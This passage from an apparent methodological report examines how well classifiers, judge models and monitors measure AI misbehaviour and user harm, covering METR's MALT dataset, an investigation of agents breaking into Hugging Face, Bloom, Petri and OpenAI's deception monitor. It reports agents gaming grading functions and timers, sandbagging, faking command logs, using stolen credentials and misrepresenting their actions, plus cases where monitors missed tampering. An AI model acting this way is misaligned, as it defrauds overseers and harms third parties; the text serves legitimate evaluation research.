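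That is a small gain for running a classifier on 10,000 conversations. With 99.5% specificity, though, even the simple version would have a margin of about 0.5 points. Auditors of rare behaviour should therefore check whether the classifier improves the estimate before reporting it as the more sophisticated option.

### When the safer-looking model deceives more

Uneven errors can create a false gap between two equally deceptive models, and they can also reverse a ranking. In this hypothetical comparison, model B deceives twice as often as model A, but its deception is subtler and its honest replies trigger fewer false flags.

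| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True deception rate | 2% | 4% |
| Classifier's recall | 90% | 70% |
| Classifier's specificity | 95% | 98% |
| Share of conversations flagged | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Rate corrected with A's error rates | 2.0% | Below zero |
| Rate corrected with the model's own error rates | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The raw flags wrongly make B look safer than A, and correcting both models' flag rates with error rates measured on A makes the mistake worse. The auditor needs human labels for conversations from each model. A larger audit would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

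*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports an actual ranking reversal, though among methods of attacking a model rather than among models. In one comparison, the method with the highest raw success rate had the lowest once the team corrected for the judge's precision. That method generates many candidate replies per request, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. Developers who use a judge's scores to choose among several model versions run a similar risk, because the top version may owe its score to a style that the judge rates highly.

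### METR's labelled transcripts

Auditors of AI agents need examples of misbehaviour to test their classifiers on, and until recently few were public. METR (2025) built the MALT dataset to fill this gap. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working as agents on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, and METR tested its monitors only on those.

METR collected the two main kinds of misbehaviour in the dataset differently. It found 103 natural cases of reward hacking by looking into suspicious scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and running automated classifiers. People then confirmed each case. METR found no natural cases of the more serious forms of sandbagging. Instead, it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage its work, then had another model edit the reasoning traces to remove any mention of the instruction.

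METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false-positive rate of around 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the reasoning trace noticeably reduced detection of sandbagging but had little effect on detection of reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the agent's code.

This task was easier than real monitoring in at least one way. METR mainly tested whether monitors could tell one kind of misbehaviour from benign work, and left out transcripts with other kinds. It also warns that its prompted examples are often obvious, and that some real sandbagging may be undetectable from a single transcript because it looks like the work of a weaker model.

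METR presumes that the 8,229 transcripts nobody reviewed are benign but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If the errors are all overlooked misbehaviour, even a perfect monitor would flag those 6% and appear to exceed the 5% false-positive budget. METR also cautions against treating the share of misbehaviour in MALT as a natural rate, because suspicious transcripts were more likely to enter the labelled set.

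### Thousands of false alarms

In October 2026 Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the best-performing models clearly beat METR's result on reward hacking but barely beat it on sandbagging. In one case that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass.

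False alarms are the main obstacle to using these auditors on a large scale. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If the auditors detect nearly all misbehaviour and have a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio implies that about 3% of transcripts contain misbehaviour. The ratio would be much worse for rarer behaviour. If one transcript in 1,000 contained misbehaviour, a million transcripts would yield about 980 real catches and 50,000 false alarms.

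Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are better suited to estimating prevalence. This makes sense because an auditor can correct a total without knowing which labels are wrong. In the running example, someone who knows the error rates can work out that about 180 of the 670 flags are real, but can't tell which ones they are.

This advantage largely disappears when the behaviour is much rarer than the false alarms. If the true rate is 0.1% and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of honest transcripts, it will flag about 5.1% of all transcripts. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated specificity could change the corrected rate from 0.1% to zero. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore most convincing for fairly common behaviour, or for classifiers with far fewer false alarms.

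### Looking for missed cases

To find missed cases, people have to label some unflagged items. In the running example, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged conversations are deceptive, or about one in 467. An auditor who labels a random sample of 500 unflagged conversations has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none of the 20.

Finding no cases in a sample of 500 unflagged conversations makes a rate above 0.6% among them unlikely, since a higher rate would produce at least one case in over 95% of such samples. But a rate of 0.6% would still mean 56 missed cases among the 9,330 unflagged conversations. With 180 cases already found, the classifier's recall could be as low as 76%.

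Auditors can also look where misses seem likely, such as just below the cut-off. This finds more cases per hour of reading, but reading near the cut-off won't find cases with very low scores. In one transcript from MALT, an agent whose task was to speed up a program altered the clock so that the program appeared to run 1,000 times faster. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR also noticed that its monitors rarely gave scores in the middle of the scale, which leaves few near-misses to read. A search therefore also needs to include randomly chosen items or use a method that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as checking for implausibly good task scores.

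Another approach is to run the classifier on cases the auditor already knows about. If it catches all 20 of 20 such cases, its miss rate could still be 14%, because a classifier with that miss rate has a 0.86<sup>20</sup>, or about 5%, chance of catching all 20. The 14% is a one-sided 95% limit, meaning that any higher miss rate would make the perfect result less than 5% likely. Larger samples give tighter limits.

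Even this limit applies only to cases like the 20 known ones. Known cases are often the easiest to find, and an auditor who found them by searching for the word "cheating" has learned little about whether the classifier catches agents that cheat without using the word. If the classifier helped find the cases, its perfect score on them is close to meaningless.

### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

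In the summer of 2026, METR investigated OpenAI's agents after they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read in full, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the transcripts and direct further analysis. They couldn't check all of its work either, because it produced well over a thousand pages of reports.

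The choice of transcripts nearly limited the findings. Redwood Research, whose staff member took part, explains that OpenAI had assembled the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that this set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR asked for a broader set, which OpenAI selected with a simple search for use of the agents' message board. To test the new set's coverage, an AI analyst tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to their senders, and linked 99 to agents in the set, a few only tentatively. This is a good way to look for missing cases because the messages came from a different source than the transcripts.

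The classifiers also missed behaviour that nobody had thought to specify. An early search for deception did not detect that agents had faked the records of their own commands. After follow-up analysis uncovered examples, METR ran a separate search for tampering and eventually found faked records in at least 96 transcripts. Elsewhere, METR combined two categories of messages that the classifier couldn't reliably tell apart, which made the resulting chart less detailed.

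METR tested its reconstructed timestamps mostly on easy cases, a weakness many validation samples share. The researchers hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours, with a median error of 12 seconds. But known times tend to cluster, so most test cases had close neighbours. Where known times were sparse, errors could be far larger, up to about nine hours. The researchers reported this limitation and asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions as a separate check.

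The AI analysts also made errors of judgment. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as something harmless. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

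Asking the same model again therefore did not protect against a bias that both analysts shared. METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that an investigation on this scale would have been impossible without AI in the time available. Better prompts helped somewhat.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but doubts that it would have detected any. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the team doesn't believe the model deceived them but has no way to confirm this. Having people label a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the model's analysis would at least give an estimate of how often the analysis left out or softened something important. A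 model that took no part in the attack and comes from another company could extend that check to more transcripts, though its labels would need validation too.

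## Published validations for values and harm to users

Researchers who study how AI models treat ordinary users often can't read the conversations, because they are private, whereas METR's investigators could open the transcripts they had doubts about. Anthropic and OpenAI have still published figures on the values that Claude expresses, on conversations that could undermine a user's judgment, and on signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users. In each case, software labelled the conversations and people checked much less material.

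### Approving a list of values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge to name the values that Claude models expressed in 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025. Their definition of a value includes any normative consideration that appears to guide a reply, whether Claude states it or only acts on it. The judge wrote its own labels, which yielded 3,307 different values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "transparency" in 17.4%. According to the paper's main text, human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time.

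That figure comes from 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Six annotators saw the judge's reasoning and its list of values. They thought of the values they would have named themselves, then checked whether the list covered these well and whether the judge had inferred too much or too little in its reasoning. They also reviewed three other labels on 80 conversations.

| Label | Approved | 95% interval |
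|---|---|---|
| Values Claude states or acts on | 79 of 80 (98.8%) | 93% to 99.8% |
| Values Claude states outright | 79 of 80 (98.8%) | 93% to 99.8% |
| Values the user states | 75 of 80 (93.8%) | 86% to 97% |
| How Claude responds to the user's values | 72 of 80 (90.0%) | 81% to 95% |

The paper reports the first result as 98.8% plus or minus 3.3 points, an interval that extends past 100%. The intervals above use the Wilson method, which keeps them between 0% and 100%.

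Approval is a weak test of an open-ended list because many different lists would pass. In one of the paper's examples, from a public dataset, a user asks a chatbot to shorten product titles. The judge listed "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence", which is fair but would fit many other conversations equally well. A judge that returned the same three or four service values every time might also get a high approval rate. Researchers could test for this by secretly showing annotators some lists from other conversations. If annotators approved 60% of the swapped lists, the 98.8% approval rate would be much weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy.

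Annotator approval also can't validate the frequencies, which are the paper's main results. If one judge labels a behaviour "transparency" and another labels it "honesty", an annotator may accept either label, but the two judges would produce very different rates of transparency. The sample is also too small for rare values. Three quarters of the 3,307 values appeared less than 0.04% of the time, so 80 conversations would contain any one of them about 0.03 times on average. Undesirable values such as "amorality" are in this group. Huang and colleagues used those labels to find possible jailbreaks for safety teams to investigate, which is a less demanding use than estimating a rate.

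The judge did worse at labeling Claude's response, probably because this is a harder test. It had to pick one of seven options, including "strong support", "mild support" and "strong resistance", so an annotator could check its choice against a single answer. Annotators had trouble separating mild from strong support. The judge also often chose "strong support" when Claude had only written persuasive text at the user's request. Such errors inflate the count of strong support, so its reported rate (28.2%) is probably too high.

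Two of the validated prompts produced different estimates of how often users express values. The estimate was 45.1% of conversations with the prompt that lists users' values and 64.3% with the prompt that classifies Claude's response. The first prompt counts only values that users state directly, while the second also counts those they strongly imply. Both estimates may be right under their own definitions, but someone who quotes either one without its definition could be off by 19 points.

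The paper's links between values and tasks seem more reliable, because random labelling errors would normally weaken them. For example, "healthy boundaries" is unusually common when users ask for relationship advice. However, the judge could see the topic and may have worded its labels to match. It might have written "historical accuracy" in a conversation about history but "accuracy" elsewhere.

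Huang and colleagues published their prompts and the frequency of each value. They stated that they had done no inter-rater reliability testing and called this a limitation. They also acknowledged that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in conversations with Claude. Their validation shows that people who saw the judge's lists rarely found them unreasonable, but it doesn't show whether people who hadn't seen the lists would have named the same values or agreed with each other.

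### Severity ratings within one level

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how conversations with Claude might distort users' beliefs, value judgments and actions. They rate three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- Reality distortion, as when the AI confirms a user's belief that a neighbour is spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion, as when a user lets the AI decide whether they are a good person.
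- Action distortion, as when a user sends a partner whatever message the AI writes.

Claude Opus 4.5 also rated four "amplifying factors", which are the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. It rated these and the other three measures as none, mild, moderate or severe. Among about 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential for reality distortion, and about one in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

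To validate the ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations from user feedback on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The researchers included many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, because severe cases are rare. The table compares two Claude models' ratings with this person's, and includes two baselines for a sample in which the four levels are equally common.

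| Judge | Same level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.3% (260 of 350) | 96.3% (337 of 350) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% (265 of 350) | 90.3% (316 of 350) |
| Random labels | 25% | 62.5% |
| Always "mild" | 25% | 75% |

Exact agreement was highest for authority, dependence and attachment, and lower for action distortion. In the main text, Sharma and colleagues report only that over 95% of ratings fell within one level. They give the exact matches in an appendix.

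Within-one accuracy is generous on a four-point scale. Two ratings chosen uniformly at random would count as a success 62.5% of the time, because 4 of the 16 possible pairs match exactly and 6 are one level apart. A judge that always answers "mild" fails only on severe cases. If the person had rated 10% of items severe, this judge would score 90%, about the same as Sonnet. Severe ratings could be that rare even in a sample chosen for severity, because a conversation that is severe on one scale may be "none" on most of the others. Readers would need the number of human ratings at each level to work out the real baseline, or to calculate a kappa.

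One-level errors can also change the study's main findings, which are the rates of severe cases and of cases that are at least moderate. Suppose 10,000 conversations are truly moderate and 1,000 are truly severe, and a judge mistakes 10% of each group for the other. It rates 1,900 conversations as severe, 900 correctly and 1,000 wrongly. Every rating is within one level and 90% are exactly right, but the severe rate has nearly doubled. In the actual validation, 77 of Opus's 350 ratings were off by one level. A table of how many were too high and how many too low would show whether the published rates are likely to be overestimates or underestimates.

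The 350 ratings also provide less information than 350 independent tests would. If Opus mistakes a role-play for a real crisis, it may get vulnerability, attachment and dependence wrong together. Treating the ratings as independent gives the 74.3% a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points. If errors within a conversation had a correlation of 0.3 (a made-up figure), the 350 ratings would provide as much information as 125 independent ones, and the margin would be 7.7 points. Each scale has only 50 ratings, which gives a margin of roughly 12 points.

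Fifty conversations are far too few to support the rate of severe cases. Opus rated only the 110,233 conversations that Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper screening model, passed on to it, and found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for nearly all of the severe cases. A judge could make no such mistake in 50 conversations and still have an error rate of up to 6%.

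Sharma and colleagues tested the screening model on a larger sample of 5,000 feedback conversations. The model discarded 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Because Opus supplied the reference labels, the test can't detect cases that both models missed. The screening model let through 21.6% of the feedback conversations, compared with 7.35% of the conversations in the main study, which shows how unusual feedback conversations are. Both Anthropic papers used feedback conversations for their human checks, so the accuracy they measured may not carry over to ordinary use.

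The researchers found another kind of error by reading summaries of the flagged conversations. A language model had written these summaries so that nobody would see private details. The authority scale was meant to identify users who submit to the AI, but one of the largest groups it flagged was users who did the reverse and had the AI call them "Master". Reading such summaries is a useful check when people can't read the conversations, though it can expose only the false flags that the summaries describe clearly.

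Comparisons between topics are more convincing than the absolute rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The judge's errors would have to differ greatly between topics to create a gap that large.

### Harm that users described

A risky conversation may do no damage, so Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualized" harm. They used classifiers to detect signs such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted, or acting on a false belief that Claude had confirmed. They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and actualized action distortion in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). The intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they account only for sampling error and not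 for mistakes by the classifier.

The validation here was much more limited, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers adjusted the prompts until the classifiers agreed with their own judgment on a "handful" of real cases from user feedback. They found no examples of actualized value judgment distortion, so they couldn't test that classifier on a true case, and it detected none in the main study. Because they used the same few cases to adjust the prompts and to check them, the results are weak evidence of how many other cases the classifiers would catch.

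Sharma and colleagues argue that false positives must be rare, because an error-prone classifier would have produced many false detections when they scanned a larger dataset for examples. The reasoning is sound, but its strength depends on how many conversations they scanned, which they don't report. To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.018%, they would need to scan about 17,000 harmless conversations without a false flag.

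They also describe their estimates as a likely lower bound, since many users who regret following Claude's advice never come back to say so. This is plausible, and these missing reports may well be the larger error. But the estimates are a lower bound only if the classifiers' false positives don't outnumber the cases they miss.

### Distress and attachment among ChatGPT users

OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated how many people show signs of serious trouble while using ChatGPT.

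| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

The same post reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies to serious mental health situations and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This agreement concerns ChatGPT's replies, so it doesn't validate the estimates or show how many users in distress OpenAI's system missed. Outside experts did review OpenAI's definitions, which is some evidence that OpenAI was looking for the right things, but the post gives no recall, specificity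 or precision for the detection system.

The post also doesn't report how many replies the clinicians considered undesirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician considered half of the replies undesirable, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if each considered a fifth undesirable.

OpenAI also used language models to grade replies. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in a deliberately difficult mental health test rose from 27.3% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92.6% for the October version. The addendum reports no comparison between these graders and people. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health from the new model than from GPT-4o. This supports the claim that the model improved, but it can't confirm the size of the improvement the graders measured, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o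 rather than the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI could run its graders on the replies that clinicians have already rated and publish how well the two sets of ratings agree.

Tiny error rates matter a great deal for the prevalence estimates. If OpenAI reported the raw share of users flagged, three very different situations would all produce the published 0.07% for psychosis or mania.

| True share of users | Real cases found | Other users wrongly flagged | Share flagged |
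|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | All | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| 0.07% | All | None | 0.07% |
| 0.14% | Half | None | 0.07% |

With 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's total at the time, the true number of people could be 160,000 or 1.1 million. To rule out the first row, OpenAI would need to check about 6,000 unaffected users and find no false flags. Per-user estimates are especially fragile if the system labels one message at a time. A system that wrongly flags one message in 100,000 would wrongly flag about 0.05% of people who send 50 messages a week.

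OpenAI acknowledges much of this. It calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially, and warns in a footnote that false flags may outnumber real cases when a condition is this rare. It doesn't state how many of its flags are false or whether it corrected for them. The estimates are good evidence that such conversations are a small share of use but could still involve a great many people at ChatGPT's scale. They are too uncertain to rank the three problems, and a somewhat higher or lower estimate later wouldn't show a trend.

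Two later OpenAI updates add evidence about ChatGPT's replies. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announces tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long test conversations involving suicide or self-harm. It also describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether people or a model gave the scores. Neither update revises the prevalence figures or reports error rates for detecting distress.

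### How far privacy explains the small samples

Anthropic's researchers validated their classifiers on conversations that users had submitted as feedback, because for privacy reasons they had ruled out reading the conversations in their main datasets. That restriction also kept them from labelling a random sample of the audited conversations, which is the most dependable way to correct an estimated rate.

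Privacy doesn't explain why the samples were so small. Sharma and colleagues had at least 5,000 feedback conversations and ran two classifiers on them, but a person labelled only 50. At 15 minutes each, one rater could label 500 in about three weeks of full-time work. Raters would also need support, since many of these conversations describe abuse or self-harm. Even so, having three raters label a few hundred conversations seems modest for a study of 1.5 million.

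OpenAI's position is different because some of its staff do read users' chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search. Since OpenAI already lets employees read flagged messages, it could have two or three clinicians label a random sample of them under the same confidentiality rules. If the clinicians confirmed 60% of the flags behind a raw figure of 0.07% of users, the corrected figure would be at least about 0.04%.

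Other researchers could test these classifiers on public conversations without Anthropic's help, because both Anthropic papers include their prompts. Huang and colleagues ran their prompts on a few conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT logs, to show what the output looks like. Several raters could label a few hundred WildChat conversations without seeing the judge's answers, and the researchers could publish every label. The result would apply most directly to WildChat's users and the older models they talked to, but it would also show whether people agree on these labels.

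For current models, a company could ask a random sample of users to donate a conversation. People who agree will differ from those who refuse, and the company can measure part of that difference without reading anything private. It can run the classifier on the donated conversations and all the others, compare flag rates by topic and length, and give more weight to the kinds of conversation that donors supplied too rarely. Weighting won't help with conversations that hardly anyone would donate, and users in a suicidal crisis may be the least likely to agree.

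A company can also publish a classifier's error rates when it can't share any examples. OpenAI (2026) released a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, which outsiders can't lawfully collect to check the results. The card has separate sections on offline tests, performance across demographic groups, precision in live use and known limitations. A similar document for the distress estimates could list how many flagged and unflagged conversations people had checked and how many labels they had overturned, without revealing anything about any user.

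## Published validations for deception and other model misconduct

Simulated audits in which a language model plays the user put nobody's privacy at risk, so the developer can have people read as many transcripts as it likes. But the published validations of classifiers for deception, sabotage and similar misconduct use few human labels, don't describe the labels, or compare one model with another.

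### Forty transcripts for twelve behaviours

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, a language model invents scenarios that might provoke it, and another plays the user and simulates any tools. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or higher. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge.

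To check the judge, researchers hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 language models (12 according to an appendix) score the same transcripts. They compared the scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the people rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

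With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.86 correlation runs from about 0.72 to 0.93, so Opus's scores clearly track the human ones across this mixture of behaviours. But there are only three or four transcripts for each behaviour, so the overall correlation could still be high even if Opus scored the blackmail transcripts at random. Gupta and colleagues also picked transcripts from across the range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation, because it is easier to order a 2 and a 9 than two transcripts that both deserve about a 3. Most transcripts from a well-behaved model would deserve similar, low scores.

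Spearman's correlation also can't detect a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. If people score three transcripts 2, 5 and 6 and the judge scores them 4, 7 and 8, the correlation is perfect, but two transcripts reach the cut-off of 7 by the judge's scores and none do by the human scores. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale. This is good evidence that Bloom can find flagrant cases, but weaker evidence for its rates, which also depend on whether a borderline transcript gets a 6 or a 7.

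Gupta and colleagues found no systematic error in the few cases where one of Opus and the human labeller gave a high score and the other a low one. They attribute these disagreements to technical jargon and to different readings of borderline behaviour. But they don't report agreement between human labellers, so readers can't tell whether a second person would have sided with Opus or with the first person in these cases, or whether the two people's scores would have reached 0.86 agreement overall.

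The team finished the judge's prompt before labelling the 40 transcripts, which is the right order. However, they had refined that prompt by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, the two models that ranked highest, and they acknowledge that this probably helped both. The comparison therefore shows which model works best with this prompt. Another model might do as well with a prompt refined on its own mistakes.

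They also tested whether judges score consistently, by having them score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models were very consistent, and Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially on transcripts with high average scores, which are the ones an auditor most wants to get right. Averaging several scores would remove much of GPT-5's variation, but it would not correct a mistake that Sonnet 4 makes every time. Norman and colleagues found that judges can be both highly repeatable and badly biased. The Judge Reliability Harness, software by Dev and colleagues, includes a more demanding test, which checks that a score stays the same when only the wording changes and changes when the meaning does.

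### Ten planted quirks

Gupta and colleagues also ran a known-groups test, which checks whether a tool can separate models that ought to differ. For each of ten "quirks", such as flattery, excessive deference to users and deliberately poor work on safety research, they instructed one copy of a Claude model to show the quirk and gave another copy no such instruction. Bloom ran three sets of 50 conversations with each copy, and neither the model playing the user nor the judge had access to the instruction. Bloom separated the two copies for nine of the ten quirks.

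This is better evidence than the 40 transcripts in one respect, because the team knew which copy it had altered and didn't have to rely on anyone's judgment of the transcripts. But the test was fairly easy, because the team used the same description of each quirk to instruct the altered copy and to tell Bloom what to look for. The copy's behavior may therefore have matched the judge's definition closely, whereas a bad habit that a model picked up during training wouldn't have been based on that definition.

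The test also covers the whole tool, not only the judge. In a follow-up, Gupta and colleagues kept Opus 4.1 as judge and changed the model that played the user. For one quirk, a tone that grows more energetic as the conversation goes on, the altered and ordinary copies differed by only about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user, and by about 6 points when other models did. An auditor who sees no difference between two models may therefore have a poor judge, or a good judge reading conversations that never provoked the behaviour.

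Bloom failed to separate the altered model from the ordinary one for the self-promotion quirk, on which both scored high. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the scores were similar because the ordinary model promotes itself about as often as the altered one.

The ordinary and altered copies may well have both scored high for self-promotion because they shared the behaviour, as the Bloom researchers suggest. The researchers had considered this possibility before seeing any results, and had switched to an older model, Sonnet 3.7, whenever they knew that Sonnet 4 already had the quirk. But the scenarios may have invited the model to advertise itself, in which case almost any model would have scored high. Bloom's written summaries mention that the ordinary copy promoted itself "when explicitly prompted", and that the altered copy did so when asked to compare itself with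 human alternatives. A judge that mistook ordinary confidence for self-promotion would also have given both copies high scores.

Reading transcripts can settle which explanation is correct if the readers could have reached a different conclusion. People who built the tool, and who know that it has just failed a test, have a reason to see self-promotion in both sets. Labels from outsiders would be more convincing, provided they read the shuffled transcripts without knowing which copy produced each one or how the judge scored it. The team could also test the explanation by instructing a third copy to be modest. If Bloom measures self-promotion properly, that copy should score much lower.

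Without a check of this kind, a team could explain every missing gap by deciding that the ordinary model shares the behaviour, and Bloom would pass all ten tests whatever the scores were. Gupta and colleagues also describe no similar reading of the nine successes, where the judge might have detected a side effect of the instruction instead of the quirk itself. A cautious reader would count nine successes and one unresolved case.

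Bloom also reproduced Anthropic's earlier ranking of four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when asked to judge neutrally. This is only modest support, because the team had given Bloom four examples modelled on the original test. The ranking also changed with Bloom's settings. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement among rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.66 when the team varied the number of examples but only 0.38 when it varied how long Bloom's models reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model in nearly every version, so that finding is more reliable than the order of the other three.

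### Petri's judge

Petri looks for many kinds of misconduct at once, and Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The judge in the current version can score a transcript on 38 dimensions. According to Meridian Labs, which now maintains the tool, the judge cites specific messages to justify each score. These citations make high scores quicker for a person to check, but they help less with low scores because the judge can't cite messages it overlooked.

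When Anthropic announced Petri, it called the metrics coarse and recommended reading transcripts as well as tracking scores. The announcement leaves the details of the method to a separate technical report. Anthropic's post on the second version, *Petri 2.0* (2026), gives more detail about the scoring, but neither it nor the announcement reports a comparison between the judge's scores and human labels. The third version includes Bloom, but Bloom's correlation of 0.86 doesn't apply to Petri's own judge, which scores dozens of dimensions instead of one behaviour that a researcher has described in detail.

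For the results it published with version 2.0, Anthropic had three models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, judge every transcript. Two auditor models each ran all 181 scenarios on every tested model, producing 362 transcripts per tested model and 1,086 scores on each dimension. Using several judges makes it less likely that one judge's leniency decides a ranking, but it can't remove errors that all three share. The two models that did best, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, come from the same companies as two of the judges, and Opus 4.5 helped judge itself. Publishing each judge's ranking separately would show whether any of them favours its own company's models.

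The 1,086 scores are also much less informative than 1,086 independent observations, because each scenario contributes six of them. If those six always agreed, the sample would be only as informative as 181 scores, and a confidence interval that treated all the scores as independent would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.4.

Anthropic cautions that Petri's scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with each other, because the absolute values depend on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. A deception score of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that a model deceives 5% of the time, even in Petri's scenarios.

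Even a comparison of scores can mislead if the scenarios change. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, several models scored lower for drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later in the conversation, among mundane material. Even if the judge scored every transcript correctly, the lower scores would not show that the models had better judgment than before.

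Anthropic also read transcripts to explain why Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored unusually high for deceiving users. Grok often acted on its own initiative and then misrepresented what it had done when questioned. This confirms that at least some of the high scores were justified. It doesn't show how much deception the judges missed in the models that scored low, which matters more for a developer hoping to release a model.

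In a critique of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema argues that Anthropic measures how often the model treats an audit as a test but hardly estimates how this changes its behaviour. Labelling audit transcripts can't provide that estimate, even with a perfectly accurate judge, because every transcript comes from a test.

### OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of running a monitor on reasoning traces from a large, representative set of real ChatGPT conversations instead of simulations. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses by o3, an older reasoning model, and about 2.1% of responses by a nearly final version of gpt-5-thinking.

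OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. A false "I've saved the file" would qualify, whether or not the model meant to mislead anyone. The total combines minor and more worrying kinds of deception. gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in only one category, which covers cases where the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it to. In many of these cases, there was no relevant source to cite. Many readers would more readily call the omission disobedience, or even good judgment, than deception.

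On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. It doesn't state who labelled the conversations, how many there were, or what share were deceptive. Precision depends on that share. If half of 1,000 test conversations were deceptive, the monitor would catch 420 of them and, at 81% precision, falsely flag about 99 of the 500 honest ones, or 20%. At that false-positive rate, it would have flagged about a fifth of ordinary traffic, but it flagged less than 5%. So either a much smaller share of the test set was deceptive, or its honest conversations were harder to classify than usual, in which case the 81% doesn't describe ordinary traffic.

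If the precision and recall held for ordinary traffic, false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. But precision and recall can only be the same for both models if the monitor had a lower false-positive rate on gpt-5-thinking. The table shows the true rates if recall is 84% and the false-positive rate is the same for both models.

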